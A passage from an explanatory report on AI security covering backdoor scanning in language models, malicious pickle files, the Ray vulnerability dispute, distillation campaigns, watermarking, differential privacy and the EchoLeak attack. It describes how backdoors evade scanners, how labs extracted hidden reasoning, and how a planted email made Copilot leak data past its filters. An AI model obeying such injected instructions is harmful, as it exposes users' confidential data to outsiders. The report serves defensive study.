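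Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find a trigger defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to such a trigger. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

The most promising scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor more precisely than their clean training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reported this tendency in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft. When they gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.

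The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings and extracts the strings that recur most. It then adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, meaning that the model processes it almost separately.
- The model's output becomes less random.
- The output differs from what the model would have written without the candidate.

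Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. Part of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile reply, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, the scanner would still have about an even chance of raising no false alarms on 13 models, and an organisation that scanned 1,000 clean models would get about 50.

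The team also ran two earlier scanners on many of the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the reply instead of the trigger, so it works only for fixed replies. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the tester must know the harmful behaviour.

| Model with a fixed-reply backdoor | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
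| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's researchers ran these comparisons themselves and found lower rates for both competing methods than the original papers reported. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed in each group, so they may be slightly off.

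The larger uncertainty is how far the 88 per cent applies to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, so in effect the test covered one backdoor in several kinds of model. The attackers in the test also planted it by fine-tuning, and in the models that Microsoft poisoned this way, half of the training examples contained the trigger. Poisoning a pretraining dataset with 250 documents gives a far lower concentration, and a model may memorise such rare examples less well.

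The scanner would probably have difficulty detecting the 2025 gibberish backdoor. Gibberish makes the output more random, so the second sign would count against the true trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues set up the final test to look for replies that resemble one another or for insecure code, and gibberish is neither. They note that one could add tests for other behaviour, but this would require anticipating the behaviour.

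Topic-based backdoors seem even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers.

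An attacker might also make the trigger more exact, so that similar phrases don't activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's finding that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor, which makes it easier for a scanner to find. But when Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean text, it soon stopped responding to similar phrases, while its response to the true trigger faded only slowly. Ordinary training may therefore make a backdoor harder to find, at least for a time.

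Microsoft recommends its scanner as one component of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through a provider's interface must rely on the provider to scan it. A model's operator could also monitor the model while it is in use. *ConfGuard* (2025) proposes watching for replies in which the model assigns abnormally high probability to every successive token, which is typical of a fixed reply planted by an attacker. This method detects a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger, and it would probably miss a backdoor that produces varied output, such as gibberish or insecure code.

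## Malicious model files and vulnerabilities that scanners miss

A backdoor learned from poisoned data leaves no malicious code for a malware scanner to find. But attackers also hide ordinary malicious code in model files and break into the software that trains and runs models. Organisations have long scanned files for malware and servers for known flaws, so conventional controls should stop both kinds of attack, but those controls failed in two well-documented cases, one on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other in the AI framework Ray.

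### Model files that can run code

Many developers save their models with pickle, a Python module for storing objects in files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. Some of these instructions can call Python functions, including ones that start programs or open network connections. Anyone who loads a stranger's pickle file therefore lets the stranger run code on their machine. The format is designed to allow these calls, so developers can't remove the risk by fixing a bug.

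The obvious precaution is to load pickle files only from trusted sources, but people use Hugging Face to share models with strangers. The platform therefore scans uploaded files with a tool called Picklescan and puts a warning next to those that look unsafe.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on the platform that contained malicious code but had no warning. Loading either file would have given a remote attacker command-line access to the victim's computer. The company thinks Picklescan probably missed the files because they were compressed in an unusual way, a technique it called nullifAI. The compression also stopped PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit, from opening the files normally, and neither model imitated a well-known one. For these reasons ReversingLabs thought the models were a trial run. It reported no victims.

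The files were also broken shortly after the malicious instructions. To test whether this affected detection, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk, and a second copy with a small error near the end. Picklescan flagged the intact file. On the broken copy, it stopped with an error and reported no dangerous functions, yet loading that copy still wrote the text to disk before the load failed. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas Python runs each instruction as soon as it reads it.

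### Why a blocklist fails open

A control "fails open" if it lets an input through when it cannot complete its check. Picklescan failed open on broken files, but this was fairly easy to fix. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

Picklescan's larger weakness is its reliance on a blocklist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. Any function missing from the list passes. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx had already found unlisted functions that could run code. The list grows with each discovery, but new Python libraries keep adding functions that nobody has assessed.

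An allowlist instead accepts only functions that someone has judged safe. It rejects everything else, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure function. But it raises false alarms on harmless models with unusual components, and someone has to review those alarms or users will learn to ignore them.

Malicious pickle files could still escape detection after Picklescan was repaired. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) describes one that the security company uploaded to its own test page on Hugging Face without triggering a warning. When loaded, the file could fetch a model controlled by an attacker from the internet and substitute it for the one the user had chosen. The substitute's weights might be poisoned, and an analyst who examined only the original file would not see them.

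ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner and Trail of Bits was announcing one, so both had a reason to emphasise Picklescan's failures. Still, Hugging Face acted on the first finding, and the second came from a direct test on the live platform. Neither finding shows how many malicious files get through in practice.

### The disputed flaw in Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a large model, across a cluster of computers. Users submit jobs through an interface that, at the time, did not check who they were, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster.

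In late 2023, researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the missing check on who submits jobs. It argued that Ray exists to run code and that the documentation tells users to keep clusters inside a protected network. The flaw still got an entry, CVE-2023-48022, in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. The entry is labeled "disputed", which means the CVE Program takes no side.

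Because the flaw was labelled as disputed, many scanners ignored it and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not include it, as Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explained in March 2024. A security team could scan its servers and find nothing. Meanwhile, attackers were using the flaw to mine cryptocurrency on victims' hardware. Oligo also found exposed database passwords, access to cloud accounts, and Hugging Face tokens with which an intruder could overwrite an organisation's published models.

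MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry dates the start of the campaign to September 2023, before the CVE entry existed. The evidence for that date is indirect. The first mining program that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but the internet address it used had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* attributed the attacks to misconfigured clusters and offered a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. An ordinary firewall rule would have kept the attackers out, which supports Anyscale's explanation. But Oligo noted that Ray's official guide to one common setup encouraged users to expose the dashboard, and the industry experts Oligo consulted had not known about the job interface.

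Network isolation, the preventive control, was therefore available and would have worked. Vulnerability scanners, the detective control, should have revealed that it was missing, but they usually compare the software version on a machine with a list of flawed versions. The danger in Ray came from how people had connected it to the network, which Anyscale's tool tests directly.

### The second wave

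By November 2025 the major databases listed the flaw, but attackers were still using it. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group's campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread mining software to every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to look for more. To avoid attention, they limited the software to about 60 per cent of the available processing power and named it to resemble normal system processes. One compromised server exposed 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets.

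Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo estimated that 200,000 to 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These servers were not necessarily compromised, and some were decoys researchers set up to attract attackers.

Better records had not solved the problem because they offered no fix to install. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database used for automatic scanning, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version of Ray up to 2.49.2 as affected. In May 2026 it still listed the flaw as having no available solution. According to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), GitHub did not review its own advisory until 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication.

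The listed version range is also misleading. Releases between 2.49.2 and 2.52.0 fall outside it but had the same open interface, so a scanner that relies on the range would not flag them. Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, which requires a shared secret to submit a job, but users had to turn it on.

The security company VulnCheck tried to record that last problem as a separate vulnerability in November 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE Program had the entry withdrawn six days later because it judged that the entry was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the existing entry.

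Ray's developers are making authentication the default in stages. According to the Ray documentation, version 2.59 turns it on for local clusters, but a cluster started from the command line without a token still runs, with a warning. From version 2.61, authentication is on by default everywhere, and a cluster without a token will not start unless its owner has explicitly opted out. Clusters that nobody upgrades keep the old default.

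A different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, was handled in the usual way, with a fix in version 2.52.0. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack in August 2026. Anyone who upgraded to exactly 2.52.0 and kept the default settings would have fixed this flaw but left the disputed one open.

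### What a vulnerability record needs

Automatic scanners can use a vulnerability record only if it identifies the product and its affected versions. Security teams also need a severity score, to decide what to deal with first, and a fix, usually a newer version. Most records also give a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list to CVE that describes general kinds of mistake.

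The Ray record had a product and a score, but it had no fix and its range of versions was unreliable. Its weakness type also seems a poor description of an interface that gives anyone access. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf.

The affected versions are even harder to record for a flaw in a model's learned behaviour than for a flaw in conventional software. Suppose researchers find a type of prompt that gets a popular downloadable model to ignore its safety training in 30 out of 100 attempts. Thousands of people may have fine-tuned and renamed copies of the model, and only some of those copies will have inherited the weakness. If the model is instead available only through a provider's interface, the provider may change it without changing its name. In both cases,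 nobody can reliably specify which versions are affected.

The other fields are also hard to fill in. Retraining might reduce the rate from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100, but that may not count as a fix. Severity depends on what the model can do, since a weakness that is a nuisance in a chatbot that writes poems is a serious danger in an agent that can make payments.

Flaws in a particular application are easier to record, because a company controls the product and can change the code around the model. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, received a CVE entry on this basis.

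### How the public databases treat AI flaws

The CVE Program has been trying to decide how to handle AI vulnerabilities. In January 2025, it noted that a survey by its AI working group had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025), a sign that people still disagreed about what an AI vulnerability was. The group has drafted guidance on when to assign CVE numbers to flaws in AI products, covering prompt injection and models that run code when loaded. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

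*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) also treats CVE's readiness for AI as an open question. It sorts entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and those that involve adversarial attacks on models. Picklescan's failures and the Ray flaw would both belong to the supply chain group, which is closer to ordinary software than the adversarial attacks group is.

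CVE guidance for a pilot project could make flaws like Ray's harder to record. The CVE Program advises participants not to assign a number if untrusted users can reach a flaw only in an installation that the supplier does not support. Anyscale does not support Ray clusters that are open to the internet, so the Ray flaw might never have received an entry under this rule. The rule would spare maintainers many irrelevant reports, but it would also let suppliers decide through their documentation what counts as a vulnerability, even when many users ignore that documentation.

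CWE has gone further in describing weaknesses specific to AI. Robust Intelligence (2024), an AI security company, reported that a CWE working group was reviewing AI-related submissions and publishing new entries. CWE now has entries for inadequate handling of adversarial inputs and for untrusted text in a language model's prompt. These entries give people shared names for kinds of mistakes, but a scanner cannot use them to check whether a particular model is affected.

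NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds severity scores and product lists to CVE entries. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer do this for every entry. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind.

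NIST now gives priority to flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm and lists the rest as not scheduled for immediate attention. It also moved its backlog of entries published before March 2026 into the unscheduled group. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one. Users can ask NIST to process a particular entry, but only if they already know about it. The change affects all kinds of software, but it could cause particular problems for AI tools with few users, because their entries may lack the product lists that scanners need.

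AI is also adding to the number of reports. At a July 2026 forum on AI systems that find vulnerabilities, participants described duplicate reports, false positives and invented findings that take maintainers time to check (CVE Program, 2026). One speaker pointed out that a CVE entry identifies a vulnerability but does not show whether an organisation should fix it first. Teams that depend on the databases may therefore receive more entries with less information in each.

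### Safer formats, signatures and bills of materials

The simplest defence against malicious pickle files is to use a format that cannot contain instructions. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores only a model's weights and a short description of how they are arranged. Loading such a file does not run any code from it, so the nullifAI technique would not work. A bug in the loading software could still let an attacker in, but the maintainers could patch it like any other coding error.

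Some models need extra code to run, which their publishers supply separately. ReversingLabs recommends this separation because reviewers can examine the code without extracting it from the model file. Reviewers still have to examine the code, and a safe format has no effect on a backdoor in the weights.

Safetensors is now common, and Hugging Face's main software library saves models in it by default. But ReversingLabs said in 2025 that pickle was still widely used because developers put convenience before security. Hugging Face considered banning pickle files or leaving them alone, but decided to allow and scan them. An organisation can be stricter and refuse to load pickle files, but it would then have to convert or give up some older models.

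Model signing, in which a publisher approves a file with a secret key, addresses a different threat. The people who uploaded the nullifAI models could have signed them, so a signature helps only if the user has decided in advance which publishers to trust. Signing would be more useful against someone who had stolen a Hugging Face token from a Ray cluster. The thief could replace the organisation's model but could not produce a valid signature for the replacement, unless the signing key was also on that cluster.

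The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. But a signature protects only users who check it, and there is little public evidence of how many do.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and sometimes details of the training. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established software formats, can now describe these as well, but their availability does not show how many organisations use them for this purpose. The main use of an AI bill of materials is to help an organisation keep track of what it has. Its contents are only what the compiler of the list has stated, and they do not prove that the components are safe.

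Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that Ray can be hard to find because teams often install it as a Python package inside a larger AI system. An accurate bill of materials would have revealed every copy. In early 2024, however, an organisation that compared its bill of materials with Google's database would have found no match for the disputed flaw. The bill of materials would not normally have recorded whether the cluster was open to the internet either, so someone had to test the network connection to find out.

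## Copying a model through its own interface

An intruder on an exposed Ray cluster could copy a company's model files, but a rival can get some of the same value without breaking in. The rival sends the model questions through the application programming interface (API) that paying customers use, then trains another model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and many developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Using it on someone else's model without permission is a form of model extraction. The owner's parameters never leave the server, and the new model imitates the original rather than copying it exactly.

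### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported such campaigns in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) counted more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. Google's systems reportedly recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The company named no culprit and attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private firms around the world. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described the report as a self-assessment of threats to Google's products.

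According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's queries matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

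Anthropic made the attribution itself, with high confidence, and reports that industry partners saw the same actors in some cases. It described its evidence but did not publish the logs. It also competes with the companies it named, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that February, when it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including all three from February, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation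 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory is stronger evidence than one company's word, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records. It also contains a dating error, listing GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

In a letter to US senators in June, Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to distill its AI. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* gives the count as 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, when Alibaba had not yet answered the newspaper's request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean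 of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's AI and said the whole industry uses distillation. He was right that the technique is standard, and Lichtenberg (2026) likewise placed the dispute in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins, but the technique's wide use does not rebut the allegation of fraudulent accounts.

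Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, including SenseTime, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table shows the company's counts.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
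| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which company extracted the most. Alibaba's total overlaps with the June figure, so adding the two would count some of the same activity twice. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

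### Why established controls miss extraction

Boundary protection, such as a firewall, controls what crosses the edge of a network. A company that sells access to a model deliberately lets questions and answers through, and an attacker needs only those to extract a copy of the model.

Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing traffic for sensitive material, such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. A model's answer explaining how to fix a bug contains no such material, and the company wants to sell that answer. The loss comes from millions of answers together, so the software has no single message to block. NIST has nonetheless assigned exfiltration controls to this attack.

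Rate limits restrict the number of answers, but usually for each account separately. The February campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account in total. In a later operation, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot over ten days, spread across 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, although some accounts were presumably busier. A limit low enough to stop this would make the service useless to most customers. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day at the campaign's peak, so a strict limit might have slowed them. But software that works through a task in many steps can also make hundreds of requests a day.

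Risk assessments can also miss extraction attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that these attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, and that the risk falls mainly on developers and providers. The parameters stay secret, the service keeps running and nobody tampers with it. An organisation that chooses its controls to protect those three properties could therefore conclude that it needs no controls against extraction.

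### Linking accounts and classifying queries

Providers can count queries across a whole campaign only if they know which accounts belong together. Shared payment methods, internet addresses and timing can link accounts, as they did in February. The US agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers compare their records, because the companies spread their requests across several services to avoid detection by any single one.

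Banning the linked accounts has had limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Much of the traffic passes through proxy services, which resell access in countries where the developer does not offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before acting.

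Linking also puts honest customers at risk. Suppose a provider has ten million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones (only the 24,000 is a real figure), and its system detects 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Some proxies also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and those companies could lose their service if the provider blocked the keys.

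Anthropic now asks some flagged users to prove their identity, which is milder than banning them. It also strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. As a result, genuine students and researchers face more checks.

Defenders can also classify the queries themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. The monitors described earlier for evasion attacks would be of little use here because they detect nearly identical inputs. Someone collecting training data wants variety, so a distillation classifier has to recognise a common purpose in different questions.

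Distillers can hide their purpose by using real customers' questions. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. A classifier would have little to detect in the content of these requests because they came from people with ordinary needs. The accounts used and the route the requests took would be better evidence.

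Researchers' honest work can look like distillation. Someone testing a model may send thousands of questions in the same format, all about one ability, from a script that runs day and night. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include continuous use without idle periods and new subscriptions that rapidly reach their maximum. A research team working to a deadline could show either sign. Anthropic does not give a false-alarm rate for its classifiers, so it is hard to estimate how many such teams they affect.

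### Returning less detail

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training, for example by withholding the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Some interfaces used to return these in detail. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made that technique harder, but distillation requires only the text of the answers.

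The most valuable text is often the model's reasoning, because a student model can learn from the steps as well as the result. Anthropic withholds the raw reasoning and instead returns a reference that its own systems can look up later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into the full text. In another case, a lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A defence that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail, because the attacker needs only one technique that works reliably.

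Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning before responding. With its Fable 5.1 model, it also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning, because attackers often used such edits to expose the reasoning. Developers with honest reasons to edit a conversation lose some flexibility, and researchers who study how models reason have less material.

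There is some evidence that safeguards influence which models attackers try to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity abilities of a Fable model because the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's leading model, which they considered less protected.

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distillation. According to Help Net Security, a provider might vary the style of its answers, limit the depth of their reasoning, or route the user to a weaker model without saying so. Google also has defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but has published no figure for the effect. The agencies note that companies doing the distilling test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures,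 so the alterations have to be subtle, and subtle changes may do little harm to the student model.

Secretly altered answers could especially harm research. A university team measuring how often a model gives wrong medical advice might unknowingly test a weakened version and publish misleading results. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a provider can warn only those it knows about. Researchers using ordinary accounts, perhaps to check that the provider does not treat evaluators differently, would get no warning.

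### Watermarking the answers

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers do not notice but someone with a secret key can detect. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a common design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely.

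If the two parts are equal, unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For 200 tokens, that is 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would reach it.

A model trained on watermarked text can inherit traces of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected these traces with high confidence when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, provided that they could inspect the student model. Watermarking is therefore a detective control, which could not prevent copying but could support an accusation that now depends on the accuser's private logs. It would not prove fraud, because the student model might have picked up the pattern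 from watermarked text that honest users had published online.

Watermarking a model's responses seems to do little harm to users' experience. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked ones. Watermark removal is a bigger problem. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that someone who trains a student model on watermarked text can remove the watermark it inherits, either by paraphrasing the training text in a targeted way or by counteracting the watermark in the trained student. The second method preserved what the student had learned.

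### Training data that leaks through answers

A model's answers can also reveal its training data. This may harm people whose records a developer used, and a single answer can be enough. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data word for word.

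Data-loss prevention is more useful here than against distillation, because it can recognise a telephone number in an answer. It cannot detect membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's responses to judge whether a particular record was in the model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis, even if no answer mentioned them.

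Membership inference works better on an overfitted model, which has learned its training examples too closely and tends to be noticeably more confident about them than about new ones. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on language models barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because such models train on vast datasets and see each passage only about once. A small model trained repeatedly on a few thousand medical records is probably more vulnerable.

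### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means the model would have been much the same without the record. The δ (delta) allows a small departure from the limit set by ε, and developers set it close to zero.

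With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who is 50 per cent certain that the developer used a certain record can become at most about 73 per cent certain after seeing the result. By Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 1 by the ratio between the probability of the observed result with the record and its probability without it. The definition caps this ratio at e¹, or about 2.72, so the new odds are at most 2.72 to 1, a certainty of 2.72/3.72. An attacker who started at 1 per cent could reach at most about 2.7 per cent.

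The limit holds no matter how many questions the attacker asks or how many accounts they use, because the protection is in the model itself rather than in individual answers. It holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and knows every other record in the dataset. But it applies to one record at a time, so if a person contributed ten records, the effective ε for that person could be as high as 10, which allows near certainty.

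Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each training example can change the model and adding random noise to the combined change. The noise hides individual records but also obscures some of what the model should learn. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures with ε = 8 and no additional training data, whereas ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent. Even with this loss of accuracy, the guarantee is weak, because at ε = 8 an attacker could in theory go from 50 per cent to 99.97 per cent certainty that a particular record was in the training data. Real attacks usually fall well short of that maximum.

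Google's VaultGemma (2025), a billion-parameter language model, has a stronger guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and a tiny δ. This limits the attacker who starts at 50 per cent to about 88 per cent. VaultGemma answers about 11 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Google's ordinary model of the same size answers about 40 per cent. Google described VaultGemma as generally about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has less protection.

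The agencies also suggest using differential privacy against distillation by adding noise to a model's outputs. Enough noise would make the outputs less useful for training another model, but also less useful to customers, so the agencies would combine it with rate limits and monitoring. Differential privacy's mathematical guarantee for training data does not help against distillation, because it limits what an attacker can learn about one record, while a distiller wants the general abilities that the model would have had without that record.

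## EchoLeak: prompt injection in a workplace assistant

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a business's confidential data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. The employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot would read it and follow the instructions inside. The attack, called EchoLeak, required only the employee's email address, whereas a rival who wants to copy a model through its interface needs an account, and often thousands of them.

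### What one email could do

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches that person's emails, files and chats and puts the most relevant passages into the language model's prompt with the question. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so an outsider's text can end up in the same prompt as confidential files.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in its prompt and add it to a web address in its answer. The address was presented as an image's, so the employee's browser tried to load it as soon as the answer appeared, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The attack could leak anything in the prompt, including the conversation so far and any files or messages that Copilot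 had retrieved.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the malicious email. The researchers made this likely by writing an email that matched questions on many routine topics.

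Willison (2025), a software developer, pointed out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that similar attacks had already worked against a dozen products. Copilot met all three conditions that make these attacks possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

### Why four protections failed

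Microsoft had anticipated prompt injection, and the attack had to get past four protections:

- A classifier scanned text for prompt injections before the model read it. The researchers phrased their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed other valid ways.
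- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, which did not include the attacker's. However, some of the approved Microsoft services would fetch content from other sites on request, so the attacker could use one as a relay.
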